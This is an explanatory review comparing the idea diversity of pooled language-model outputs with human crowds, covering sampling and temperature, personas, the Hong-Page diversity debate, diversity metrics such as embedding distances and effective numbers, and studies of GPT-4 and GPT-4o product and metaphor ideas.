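# Can ensembles of language models match the idea diversity of human crowds in strategy generation?

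## What is being compared, and why does the range of ideas matter?

Idea generation is the stage of planning or design at which people collect possible answers to a problem before choosing one. An organisation that wants a new strategy can give the same brief to 100 people, such as staff, customers or strangers, and pool their ideas. It can also give the brief 100 times to a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars for each idea that a company brainstorms, including meeting time, travel and overheads. An additional idea from a model costs almost nothing.

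In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) compared business ideas from a human crowd, meaning many people who answer one brief independently, with ideas the researchers produced by prompting a language model. Their contest for ideas in the circular economy, which involves reuse and recycling, drew 125 people from various industries. Each of 300 outside evaluators judged 13 of the 234 solutions. The crowd's entries were more novel, but those produced with the model scored higher on strategic viability, financial and environmental value, and overall quality. A manager who looked only at the overall scores would drop the crowd. That could be a mistake if the manager wants a wide range of ideas and the model's list is less varied.

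### How a model writes, and what it means to ask it 100 times

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can produce different answers.

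A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Suppose the model gives three possible words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, the software uses those odds unchanged. At 0.5 they sharpen to about 91%, 7% and 2%, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely word. At 2 they flatten to about 52%, 28% and 20%. Temperature changes the odds of continuations the model already ranks, so a high setting makes both unusual ideas and nonsense more likely. Terwiesch and colleagues found that settings above 1 often gave unstable output.

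A session is one conversation with a model, with no memory of any others. Within a session, the model predicts each word from all the text so far, so the tenth idea depends on the previous nine. Asking for 100 ideas in one session is therefore a different experiment from asking for one idea in each of 100 sessions. An ensemble pools the outputs of multiple sessions, which may use the same model or different ones.

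The person running the ensemble can also give each session a persona, a description of someone to answer as, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, treat a persona as a sampling cue that steers the model toward a different region of what it has learned, without giving it the abilities of the person described. They therefore predict that personas of varied, ordinary people will spread a model's ideas more widely than personas of famous innovators such as Steve Jobs and Elon Musk. Texts often mention the famous names together, so those personas may steer the model toward neighbouring regions.

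### Quality, novelty and diversity

Discussions of machine creativity often conflate quality, novelty and idea diversity. Quality is how good a single idea is, for instance how likely customers are to buy the product. Novelty is how unusual a single idea is, as judged by raters or against a reference set. Idea diversity is how different the ideas in a pool are from one another. A list that repeats one startling invention 100 times has no diversity despite the invention's novelty, while a list of umbrellas, desk lamps and bicycle locks is diverse even though none of the items is novel.

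Terwiesch and colleagues measured purchase intent, novelty and diversity for the same ideas. In 2021, before language models were in wide use, 50 MBA students had proposed products for college students at a price of $50 or less. The researchers compared 200 of those ideas with 200 from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Half of GPT-4's ideas came from the brief alone and half from a prompt that also showed six successful examples. College-age raters gave the students' ideas an average purchase intent of 40.4%, against 46.4% for GPT-4 with the brief alone and 49.3% with the examples. The students' ideas scored higher on novelty, at 40.6% against 36.7% and 36.1%, and were much more diverse. Their average textual similarity to one another was 0.22 on a scale with a maximum of 1, against 0.41 and 0.43 for the two GPT-4 pools.

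GPT-4 is several generations old, and most of the later models the same researchers tested gave more varied lists. But the pattern shows that one pool can score higher than another on quality while being slightly less novel and much less diverse.

The diversity of the contributors is distinct from the diversity of the ideas they produce. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, treat the former as a cause of the latter. They asked native and non-native speakers to write metaphors in English. Without AI, the non-native speakers produced a slightly more varied pool.

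### Why separate people range widely

People know different things. Deng and colleagues call this knowledge partitioning: each person holds a small and idiosyncratic sample of what humanity knows. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that plans routes around migration seasons, while a software engineer who prefers to sit might turn workouts into a game. Neither has to try to be different from the other. A language model has learned from text by millions of such people, but training merges them into one set of probabilities, and every session draws on the same set. (Why this pulls separate answers together is a longer story.)

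Pooling ideas also works better when people think alone first. In a team meeting only one person can speak at a time, which psychologists call production blocking. Some members leave the work to others, and some keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) also expected that pressure to conform would narrow the range of ideas a team proposes.

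They tested this on 44 students in groups of four, with each group working under two arrangements. In one, the four brainstormed together for 30 minutes, and in the other, each worked alone for 10 minutes before joining the group for 20. The mixed arrangement produced about 28 ideas per group against 12, and independent judges rated its ideas higher on average. Building on the previous idea, the supposed advantage of a team, did not raise quality. Contrary to the prediction about variance, the quality of ideas varied about as much under both arrangements, so the benefit of working alone came from more and better ideas rather than a wider spread of quality.

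### Different people search different places

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give one classic reason to want a wide range of ideas, even if the average idea in a narrow list is better. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 with the best scores and 20 picked at random, all of them competent. They claim that the random 20 can do better.

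The evidence is a computer simulation that uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, where a higher value stands for a better solution. A simulated problem solver has three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with four steps and eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three finds an improvement. Its score is the value of the point where it stops, averaged over all starting points. In a group, the members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until no member can improve.

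In Hong and Page's trials with step sizes of up to 12, the ten best individual scorers averaged 92.56 as a group over 50 trials, and ten solvers picked at random averaged 94.53. With step sizes of up to 20, the gap widened to 93.52 against 96.08. The best scorers on a given ring tend to have the same step sizes, so they get stuck at the same points, while random solvers are a little worse alone but get stuck in different places. The random groups' advantage shrank when Hong and Page doubled the group size to twenty, because twenty top scorers are more varied than ten.

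Hong and Page also offered a theorem, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that it fails as stated because it needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value. Thompson argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can improve on its solution, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing, which follows from how solvers combine. Suppose there are six solvers. If you draw 50 at random, with repeats, you will almost certainly get all six, and together they always succeed. If you instead draw 10,000 and keep the best 50, you will almost certainly get 50 copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. This is the whole proof, and it relies on identical copies of solvers, which no employer's applicant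 pool contains.

Thompson had a separate objection to the simulation. Groups built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, scored below the median random group, which suggested to Thompson that randomness explained the random groups' success. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original interpretation, and Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, say that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects Thompson's mathematical objections but grants that the point about randomisation has considerable value.

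The more serious limit comes from Grim and colleagues, who first reproduced the result, with the random group winning on 97.6% of 1,000 random rings. But on a random ring a point's value gives no hint about its neighbours, so the top scorers on one ring are merely lucky and do no better than others on the next. When the researchers smoothed the ring so that nearby solutions had similar values, some solvers did well on ring after ring, as real experts do, and groups of these solvers typically beat more diverse groups. A further replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

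Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, spells out another assumption, that all solvers judge solutions by the same standard. This assumption is reasonable for fuel efficiency but doubtful for a company's strategy or a public policy, where people disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

The remaining claim is fairly modest. People who get stuck in different places can help one another, and whether this makes up for a gap in ability depends on the problem. People are not clones, and Thompson found the assumption of clones the most artificial, but it fits language models rather well. At a temperature near 0, 100 sessions of one model are nearly identical, so repeated sessions add almost nothing.

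### Only the best idea counts

The solvers in Hong and Page's simulation build on one another's progress, which people who answer a brief separately do not do. The other classic argument fits a pooled list better. An organisation that collects 100 ideas will pursue only one or a few, so bad ideas do little harm. Girotra and colleagues describe this as preferring 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 100 merely good ones. In manufacturing, the preference would be reversed.

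They model each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of ideas and their average quality, and for the distributions that usually describe idea quality, it also rises with the spread in quality. More ideas help because if each has an independent chance F of falling below some high bar, the chance that all N fall below it is F^N, which shrinks as N grows.

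For the bell-shaped normal distribution the sum is simple:

expected best = mean + spread × e(N)

Here the spread is the standard deviation, and e(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

For example, a crowd's ideas might have a mean quality of 5.0 and a spread of 1.0, while a model's ideas have a mean of 5.5 and a spread of 0.7.

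| Number of ideas from each | Expected best, crowd | Expected best, model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| 100 | 7.51 | 7.26 |
| 1,000 | 8.24 | 7.77 |

The model is slightly ahead of the crowd when each produces 10 ideas, level at 13, and clearly behind at 100, because spread matters more relative to the average as the lists get longer. But the model can easily generate more ideas, and it catches up again with roughly 300 to the crowd's 100.

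That answer holds only if the draws are separate and somebody recognises the best idea, so the figures in the table are upper limits. If 100 sessions keep returning the same 20 ideas, the model has in effect drawn 20 times, and its expected best falls from 7.26 to about 6.81. In the student experiment, the groups' rankings of their own ideas barely matched the judges' (rank correlations below 0.2), and the mixed arrangement lost its lead in the judges' estimates of business value once the groups had picked their own favourites.

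The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones can differ. In the product experiment by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's ideas had a higher average quality than the students' ideas and about the same spread. GPT-4 should therefore do better at any length of list, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas were GPT-4's.

The model's ideas were nearly twice as similar in content as the human ideas, but they varied just as much in quality. A hundred variations on a desk organiser can range from dreadful to excellent, and ten unrelated products can all be mediocre. Girotra and colleagues had expected similar ideas to vary less in quality, since ideas that meet the same need in the same way should be about equally good.

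Variety in content still matters when the ratings look fine, because a rating at this stage is a guess about an idea's eventual worth, and similar ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that in the earlier crowd, with mean 5.0 and spread 1.0, half the variance in eventual worth comes from something all 100 ideas share, such as a bet that students want gadgets that connect to a phone. Choosing among the ideas cannot remove that shared risk, so a manager can gain by choosing only from the other half of the variance. Even if the manager could foresee each idea's worth, the expected best of 100 would drop from 7.51 to about 6.77, although each idea alone is as good and as uncertain as before.

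## How is the diversity of a set of ideas measured?

The similarity scores in the product experiment, 0.22 for the students' ideas and 0.41 for GPT-4's, come from one of several common measures. Some measures average the distances between texts, and others count the different kinds of ideas. Two measures can rank the same pools of ideas in opposite orders.

### Distances between texts

To compare texts by computer, researchers turn each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. The software is trained to give similar lists to texts with related content. You can picture each list as an arrow of length 1. The embedding similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the data of Terwiesch and colleagues, an adjustable book holder has a high similarity to an adjustable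 laptop riser and a low similarity to a strap that fastens water bottles to backpacks.

The usual score for a whole pool is the average over all pairs. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), which applies it to research ideas from models, defines the distance between two ideas as 1 minus their similarity. For N ideas:

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × the sum of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

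If three ideas have similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the distances are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and D is 0.6.

A close relative is Rao's quadratic entropy, which the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in 1982. It averages over every ordered pair, including each idea with itself:

Q = (1 / N²) × the sum of d(i, j) over all i and j

An idea's distance from itself is 0, so Q equals D × (1 − 1/N). Q is therefore 10% lower than D in a pool of ten ideas and 1% lower in a pool of 100. The distance d can be any measure of difference, not only one based on embeddings.

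A third measure compares each idea with the pool's centre, which is the average of the embeddings of all the other ideas. The mean similarity to the centre is high when the ideas are similar to one another. In a large pool, it is close to the square root of the mean pairwise similarity, so the students' pairwise mean of 0.22 corresponds to about 0.47 and GPT-4's 0.41 to about 0.64. This measure therefore adds little information to the pairwise mean.

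Neither average shows how ideas are distributed within a pool. If a pool contains only two ideas, 0.8 apart and each repeated 50 times, about half of all pairs are identical and half are 0.8 apart, so D is about 0.4. A pool of 100 different ideas, each 0.4 from every other, has about the same D.

The minimum spanning tree distinguishes these two cases. It is the shortest network of links that connects every idea in the pool, and the measure is its average link length. In the pool of two repeated ideas, 98 of the 99 links have length 0, so the average is about 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the pool of 100 different ideas. The measure reflects little of the pool's overall breadth, because two distant groups need only one long link between them. Terwiesch and colleagues calculated all three measures for their own data and for three earlier studies, and the model pools were less diverse than the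 human pools on each measure.

Diversity measures built on the same embeddings can disagree. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, with 50 answers per model for each topic. The metaphors about time were the least diverse of the 12 sets by average similarity within each model, but among the most diverse by effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread in. Most of these metaphors stayed close to the image of time as a river, but their small deviations from it pointed in many directions.

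### Counting kinds of idea

The simplest measure of diversity is the share of unique ideas. Researchers link any two ideas whose similarity exceeds a threshold, treat each connected group as one concept, and divide the number of concepts by the number of ideas. If ten ideas form six concepts, the share is 60%.

Links can chain together, though, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three count as one concept even if A and C have little in common. The threshold is also arbitrary, and the score can't exceed 100%. With a threshold of 0.80, Deng and colleagues found that 98.8% of 990 human ideas for fitness products were unique, which leaves almost no room to show that another pool is more varied.

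Deng and colleagues preferred categories. They gave each idea one label for its fitness goal, one for the psychological need it serves and one for its product form, from lists of nine, nine and ten labels. A portable dumbbell set for travellers, for example, counts as strength and muscle, convenience and access, and traditional equipment. This allows three scores:

- the number of categories that appear anywhere in the pool, up to 28
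- the number of different three-label combinations, up to 9 × 9 × 10 = 810
- the average number of labels, from 0 to 3, on which two ideas differ

Suppose one idea is a coaching subscription for endurance and another is smart equipment for strength, and both serve the desire to progress. Together they cover five categories and two combinations of categories, and they differ on two of their three labels.

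The first two scores ignore how often each category occurs. A combination counts once whether it describes one idea or 500. The effective number of ideas corrects for this. If p is the share of the pool that each kind of idea makes up, then

effective number = exp(− the sum of p × ln p)

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess what kind of idea will come next. Taking the exponential turns it back into a count. If eight of ten metaphors about time compare it to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.64, and exp(0.64) is about 1.9. The pool contains three kinds of idea but is only as varied as one with about two equally common kinds.

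| How ten metaphors divide | Kinds present | Effective number | Chance that two random draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.34 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 3.4 | 0.60 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.80 |

The last column is Rao's Q with a distance of 0 between metaphors of the same kind and 1 between metaphors of different kinds.

The effective number doesn't reflect how different the kinds are, so five types of desk organiser score the same as five unrelated products. The Vendi score corrects this by applying the same exponential to the table of similarities between ideas, so near-duplicates add little to the score.

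Measured diversity also depends on what counts as one idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model name what time was compared to in each of 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the effective number was 6.23. But 132 of the answers listed several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. Coarser labels that merged ocean and tide into river would have lowered the number further. Counting clusters of embeddings does not avoid the problem, as three standard clustering methods found 11, 14 and 31 groups in the same 750 answers.

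### Within one source, between sources, and in the whole pool

A pool of ideas from several models can be diverse because each model gives varied answers, because the models differ from one another, or both. Ecologists similarly distinguish the diversity of species within each forest plot from the differences between plots.

If two models each produce five equally common ideas, the effective number of ideas within each model is 5. The effective number for the combined pool is also 5 if both models produce the same ideas, and 10 if they share none. If they share two, each shared idea makes up a fifth of the pool and each of the other six makes up a tenth, which gives an effective number of about 7.6.

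For sources that contribute equally, the three quantities are:

- within = exp(the average entropy of the sources)
- total = exp(the entropy of the whole pool)
- between = total / within

The between value ranges from 1, when all sources have the same ideas in the same proportions, to the number of sources, when they share no ideas. In the example, it is 1 with full overlap, 1.5 with partial overlap and 2 with none. A value of 1.5 means that the two models provide as much variety as one and a half models with no ideas in common would.

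With Rao's Q, the parts add instead, so total Q equals the average Q within sources plus the Q between them. For the 12 metaphor topics, Schaeffer and colleagues report an average Q of about 0.19 within each model and 0.34 in the pool of all 15, so differences between models contribute about 0.15. This contribution is easy to misread because it can be small even when models share no ideas. In the example of two such models, if the distance is 0 between identical ideas and 1 between different ones, Q rises only from 0.8 within each model to 0.9 in the pool, although the number of ideas doubles.

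*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, averages the distance between ten answers from one model to the same prompt, and separately averages the distance between one model's answers and another's. If a model's answers are typically 0.2 apart, two batches from that model will also be about 0.2 apart. The second average therefore shows that two models tend to produce different ideas only if it is larger than the average distance within each model.

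Deng and colleagues use the order of ideas to separate the sources. They compare the first ideas of separate people or sessions to see how far apart they start. They also measure how quickly each person or session adds new categories over its ten ideas, which shows how strongly the early ideas hold back the later ones, an effect psychologists call fixation.

### Wording and meaning

The similarity between two ideas' embeddings depends on wording as well as content. One human idea in Deng and colleagues is to eat more fruit and vegetables daily to strengthen the body, and another is to eat plenty of fruit every day, especially apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. The advice is nearly the same, but the similarity is only 0.37. Two model ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, are different products but score 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a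 companion app. Because people vary their phrasing more than a model does, embeddings can overstate the diversity of human pools and understate that of model pools.

Deng and colleagues drew 100 random pools of 100 ideas from their human data and another 100 pools from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. For each measure, they divided the gap between the human and model averages by the typical variation between pools. The gap was 16.4 for similarity to the centre, which uses embeddings, about 2.4 to 3.3 times the gaps of 5.0 to 6.8 for the three category scores. But the gap for the share of unique ideas, which also uses embeddings, was only 4.6, smaller than for any of the category scores. The factor of 2.4 to 3.3 therefore applies to one embedding measure, and Deng and colleagues say it does not establish a general inflation factor. Part of it also comes from the division, because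 similarity to the centre hardly varied between model pools, and dividing by a small variation makes a gap look large.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. They had a language model rephrase all 400 product ideas, from both students and GPT-4, and measured the similarities again. Between 80% and 90% of the original gap in similarity between the two pools remained. For those ideas at least, the human pool was more varied mostly because the products themselves differed more.

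*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness of embeddings, that they give no special weight to how an idea works. For example, an engineer sees washing clothes with pressurised carbon dioxide and washing them with water near its critical point as two versions of one principle, cleaning with a pressurised fluid. The researchers showed 12 people with engineering experience an original idea and two variants, and asked which variant was closer to the original. In 233 cases with a clear majority, similarity between the full texts matched the majority's choice 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

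The embedding made most of its errors on fine distinctions. When both variants kept the original's main mechanism and only one kept its practical design, the embedding agreed with the engineers in 3% of cases. This is far below chance, which suggests that something in the wording of the variants, which a language model had written, biased the embedding toward the wrong one. When only one variant kept the mechanism and both changed the design, the embedding and the engineers agreed in 94% of cases. Embeddings are therefore more reliable for telling apart different approaches than for judging versions of one approach.

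The alternative that Yang and colleagues propose uses a language model once per idea to split the idea into parts and record each part's purpose, mechanism and practical design. Its judgments matched the engineers' 87% of the time. To measure the coverage of a whole pool, the method takes the strongest link any idea has to each concept and adds these up. If three ideas touch a concept with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the concept adds 0.8 to the score, so a fourth similar idea adds almost nothing. The test used only model-written ideas, so it does not show how well the method handles the looser phrasing of a human crowd.

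Labels from a model carry the opposite risk, since two different ideas can share every label. A resistance band for hotel rooms would probably get the same three labels as the portable dumbbells, and the category scores would treat them as one idea. A model first described the psychological needs in Deng and colleagues' data with 106 labels, which the final scheme reduced to nine groups. This may be sensible, but the score doesn't count differences within each group.

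Grouping responses into ideas can also miss rare ideas. In one test, Schaeffer and colleagues had a model sort 100 metaphors at a time into ideas and kept only ideas with at least ten metaphors. When they asked for unusual imagery, the share of metaphors that fitted no kept idea rose from 20% to around 40%, while the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra unclassified metaphors might have been many new ideas or stray variation, and the procedure could not distinguish the two.

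Labelling the same ideas with a second model partly checks the labels. Two models from different companies gave the same label to Deng and colleagues' ideas 77% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The human pool contained 208 combinations under one model's labels and 224 under the other's. This agreement shows that the labels are stable, but both models could make the same mistakes.

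### What to compare a score with

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, while answers to unrelated prompts scored about 0.11. Shared topic, length and style account for much of the difference. The right baseline depends on the question, and the choice is central to a dispute over whether different models converge.

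Diversity scores from different embedding models are not comparable. In the metaphor data, the average similarity between texts from the same language model was 0.805 with one embedding model and 0.831 with another, for the same texts. Interpreting a raw score therefore requires a reference pool of ideas written for the same brief and scored with the same embedding model.

To show that models produce a narrower range of ideas than people, researchers have to compare them with human answers to the same prompt. Without those answers, there is no way to know whether a model that repeatedly compares time to a river has collapsed onto one idea or is faithfully reproducing a comparison people have made since antiquity. Researchers also need to check that the human answers make sense, because a pool of nonsense can score as highly diverse on distance measures.

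The pools must also be the same size. A count of kinds tends to rise as a pool grows, and a share of unique ideas tends to fall as repeats accumulate. Deng and colleagues' data show how much this can change the result:

| Score | Pool size | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category combinations | 100 ideas | 59 | 40 |
| Category combinations | 990 ideas | 208 | 89 |
| Share of unique ideas | 100 ideas | 99% | 86% |
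| Share of unique ideas | 990 ideas | 99% | 48% |

The diversity of two sets of ideas should be compared using pools of the same size. The 100 human ideas covered 59 combinations and the 990 model ideas covered 89, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model is more diverse. That comparison may be useful to someone who can get model ideas almost free, but it addresses cost, not diversity. The result also depends on the size of the matched pools. People covered about 1.5 times as many combinations as the model at 100 ideas each and about 2.3 times as many at 990, because the model repeated itself more as the pool grew.

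### When the crowd uses a model

Human ideas for comparison have become harder to collect because researchers often recruit crowds online for small payments, and participants can paste the question into a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a survey on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants, in which around a third of respondents in the summer of 2024 reported using a model for open-ended questions. Model use made answers more uniform. Another study the paper describes found that asking crowdworkers not to use models, or showing the instructions as images, reduced model use but did not end it.

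Answers that people paste in from a language model make the crowd look less diverse than it is, and so make models look closer to human. As an extreme case, suppose 100 people would have had 100 different ideas, but 33 of them paste in the idea that one model gives most often. The pool still contains 68 ideas, but its effective number falls from 100 to about 32. Real pasted answers vary more, so the loss would be smaller.

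Estimates of how often crowd workers submit AI-written answers differ widely. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds reported seeing answers written by models. About a third of those 44 gave high similarity between different workers' answers as a sign. If researchers remove answers because they look alike, they artificially raise the diversity of the human pool. Terwiesch and colleagues, by contrast, cite audits that put AI contamination on Prolific at about 4% and possibly below 1%. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also reports that such submissions are rare, but adds that they are routinely approved. These figures may not conflict, because a participant who only has to click a rating has less reason to use a chatbot than one who has to write ten product ideas.

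To screen out people who might have used a language model, Deng and colleagues excluded anyone who spent more than 10% of the session away from the survey screen, which cut their first sample from 121 people to 99. This check cannot detect someone using a model on a phone. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three prompts in a small pilot but dropped it because they suspected models had written most of the answers, so their study has no human baseline. The students' product ideas predate ChatGPT, so they avoid this problem, but a crowd broader than one MBA class might have produced a different range of ideas.

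## How does one model, sampled many times, compare with a crowd?

The Divergent Association Task is the simplest brief that researchers have given to both people and models. It is a creativity test that takes about two minutes and asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Software turns the words into embeddings, averages the distances between them and multiplies the result by 100. Most people score between 50 and 100. Listing both "shoes" and "soccer" lowers the score, while listing both "rosemary" and "prickle" raises it because their embeddings are far apart.

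Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people from English-speaking countries with 500 fresh sessions of each model. GPT-4 scored above the average person, and Google's GeminiPro scored about the same. The later GPT-4 Turbo scored notably lower than GPT-4. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people. That last comparison is demanding because it sets a model's typical score against people selected for high scores. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies near the 79th percentile. At a high temperature, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

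These scores measure the variety within one list, not the diversity of a pool of lists. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's lists. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%. At these rates, two lists from GPT-4 Turbo both contain "ocean" at least 81% of the time, while two people both write "car" about once in 5,000 pairs. Each model list was varied, but the 500 lists were largely similar to one another. GPT-4's good scores did not come from this repetition, though, since a higher temperature raised the scores and reduced the repetition.

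In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected 700 lists from each of 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that scores on this test rose with model size, but by less and less. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, had earlier found no significant improvement on the test over two years of releases. Human averages also differ between studies. The 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' data averaged 80.86, while those tested by Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, averaged 76.95. A model that scores 79 would be above one human average and below the other, so small leads on this test mean little.

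The other common test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a brick. Models tend to have high average scores. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, researchers repeated an earlier comparison, then changed the instructions and the time allowed because they thought the original conditions had put people at a disadvantage. The models kept their higher average under both versions, but their lead on each participant's best answer disappeared under the new one.

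Terwiesch and colleagues went back to the data from several such experiments and measured how similar the ideas in each pool were. Lower figures mean more diversity:

| Brief | Model | Similarity among human ideas | Similarity among model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | GPT-3 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Consequences of an imagined event | GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Products for college students | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
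| Unmet needs in the circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Solutions to those needs | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |

The ranges in the last two rows cover six ways of prompting. The only small gap comes from GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, so the table cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. Terwiesch and colleagues lean toward the view that the gap grows with the complexity of the task.

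### How many people is one answer worth?

If separate sessions repeat one another, 100 sessions should match fewer than 100 people. An early estimate favoured the models. *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on 13 creative tasks in three domains. The best models, Claude and GPT-4, ranked at the 52nd percentile of individual people. The paper estimated that ten answers from one model were as creative, collectively, as 8 to 10 people, and that every two additional answers were equivalent to one more person. Cambridge Judge Business School publicised the finding in *New study challenges belief that AI can’t handle creative tasks* (2024).

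At that rate, 100 answers would match about 54 people, and matching each further person would always take two more answers. Later data suggest that the number needed rises. In the fitness-product data of Deng and colleagues, people's lead over GPT-4o in combinations of categories widened as the pools grew from 100 ideas to 990. If coverage grows smoothly between those two sizes, GPT-4o needs about 300 ideas to match 100 human ones, and its 990 ideas match only about 210. That is about three model ideas per human idea in the first case and nearly five in the second. This is a rough interpolation on a different task, and it counts ideas instead of people, so it does not contradict the estimate for ten answers, where a model has had little chance to repeat itself.

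Hu, Jiang and colleagues, from the same Cambridge group, later compared 4,541 ideas from teams of model agents with 341 from human teams on six problem-solving tasks (*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*). The model teams' ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on creativity, a very large gap. But this doesn't show whether the 4,541 ideas span a wider range than the 341.

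### Product ideas

The product experiment by Terwiesch and colleagues is the fullest comparison of a single model with people on a realistic brief. GPT-4 wrote its first pool of ideas ten at a time. When the conversation became too long for the model to process, the researchers gave it short summaries of its earlier ideas and asked for different ones, so the ideas were not independent. Even with these instructions, GPT-4's ideas were much less diverse than the students'.

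The researchers then tried other procedures, mostly with GPT-4o. They scored each pool by the average distance between its ideas, so higher figures now mean more diversity:

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o with randomly drawn student personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving a problem that a student had picked | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with a random design constraint, such as folding flat | 0.735 |
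| GPT-4o drafting ideas, then revising them to be bolder and more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o after reading a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with the brief alone | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 with the brief alone | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o asked twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o giving one idea in each session | 0.452 |

The bottom row is the closest equivalent to a crowd in which everyone answers alone, without seeing anyone else's ideas. Working independently helps people come up with a wider range of ideas, but here it produced the least diverse pool.

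The likely reason is how the researchers built the pool for GPT-4o with the brief alone. They generated 20 batches of 100 ideas and drew 100 ideas at random from the total. Only about 5% of the pairs in such a sample come from the same batch, so most of the ideas being compared were generated separately, as they are in one-idea sessions. But a one-idea session always gives the model's first idea, whereas most ideas in a batch of 100 come after the model has used up its most obvious answers. A manager who sends a model the same short question 100 times is therefore using it in close to the worst way for diversity.

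In the condition where people chose the problem, GPT-4o took each of 100 student ideas and proposed ten products that solved the same problem in a different way. The researchers kept one at random. This closed about two-thirds of the diversity gap between the students and GPT-4o given only the brief, which suggests that much of a crowd's variety comes from the problems people notice. The circular-economy data fit this, since people's lists of unmet needs were already far more varied than GPT-4's. Terwiesch and colleagues recommend that people find the problems and models propose the solutions.

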